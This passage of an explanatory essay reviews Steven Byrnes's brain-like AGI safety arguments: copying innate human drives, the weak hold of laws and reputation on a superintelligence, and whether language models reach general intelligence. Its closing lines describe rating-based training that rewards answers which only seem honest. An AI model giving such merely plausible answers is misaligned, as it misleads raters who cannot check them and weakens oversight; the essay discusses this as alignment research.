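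*Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes getting self-interested people to act well towards others as a problem for whole societies. If human decency depends partly on laws and reputation, copying innate drives into an AI will reproduce only part of what causes it. Byrnes agrees that culture matters but thinks genes explain much of adult motivation. Laws and reputation would also restrain a superintelligence less than they restrain people, so it matters more that its own motives are good.

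Those motives may not have to be human-like. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, they only have to together produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations an AI actually meets. Byrnes values the human model because people know a lot about how it goes wrong, but he admits that it would be surprising if copying biology were the best plan.

The most important practical objection is that today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a summary of Byrnes's revised series, reports his view that these models are not AGI and have large gaps in their ability to do long, independent work. Language models have been narrowing those gaps quickly, so relying on that view is riskier than it was in 2022. *Asterisk* accepts that if language models alone can reach general intelligence,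 Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

His point about Hugh would still apply, because developers also train language models with rewards based on people's ratings. A rater who cannot check an answer will reward one that seems honest, whether or not it is.
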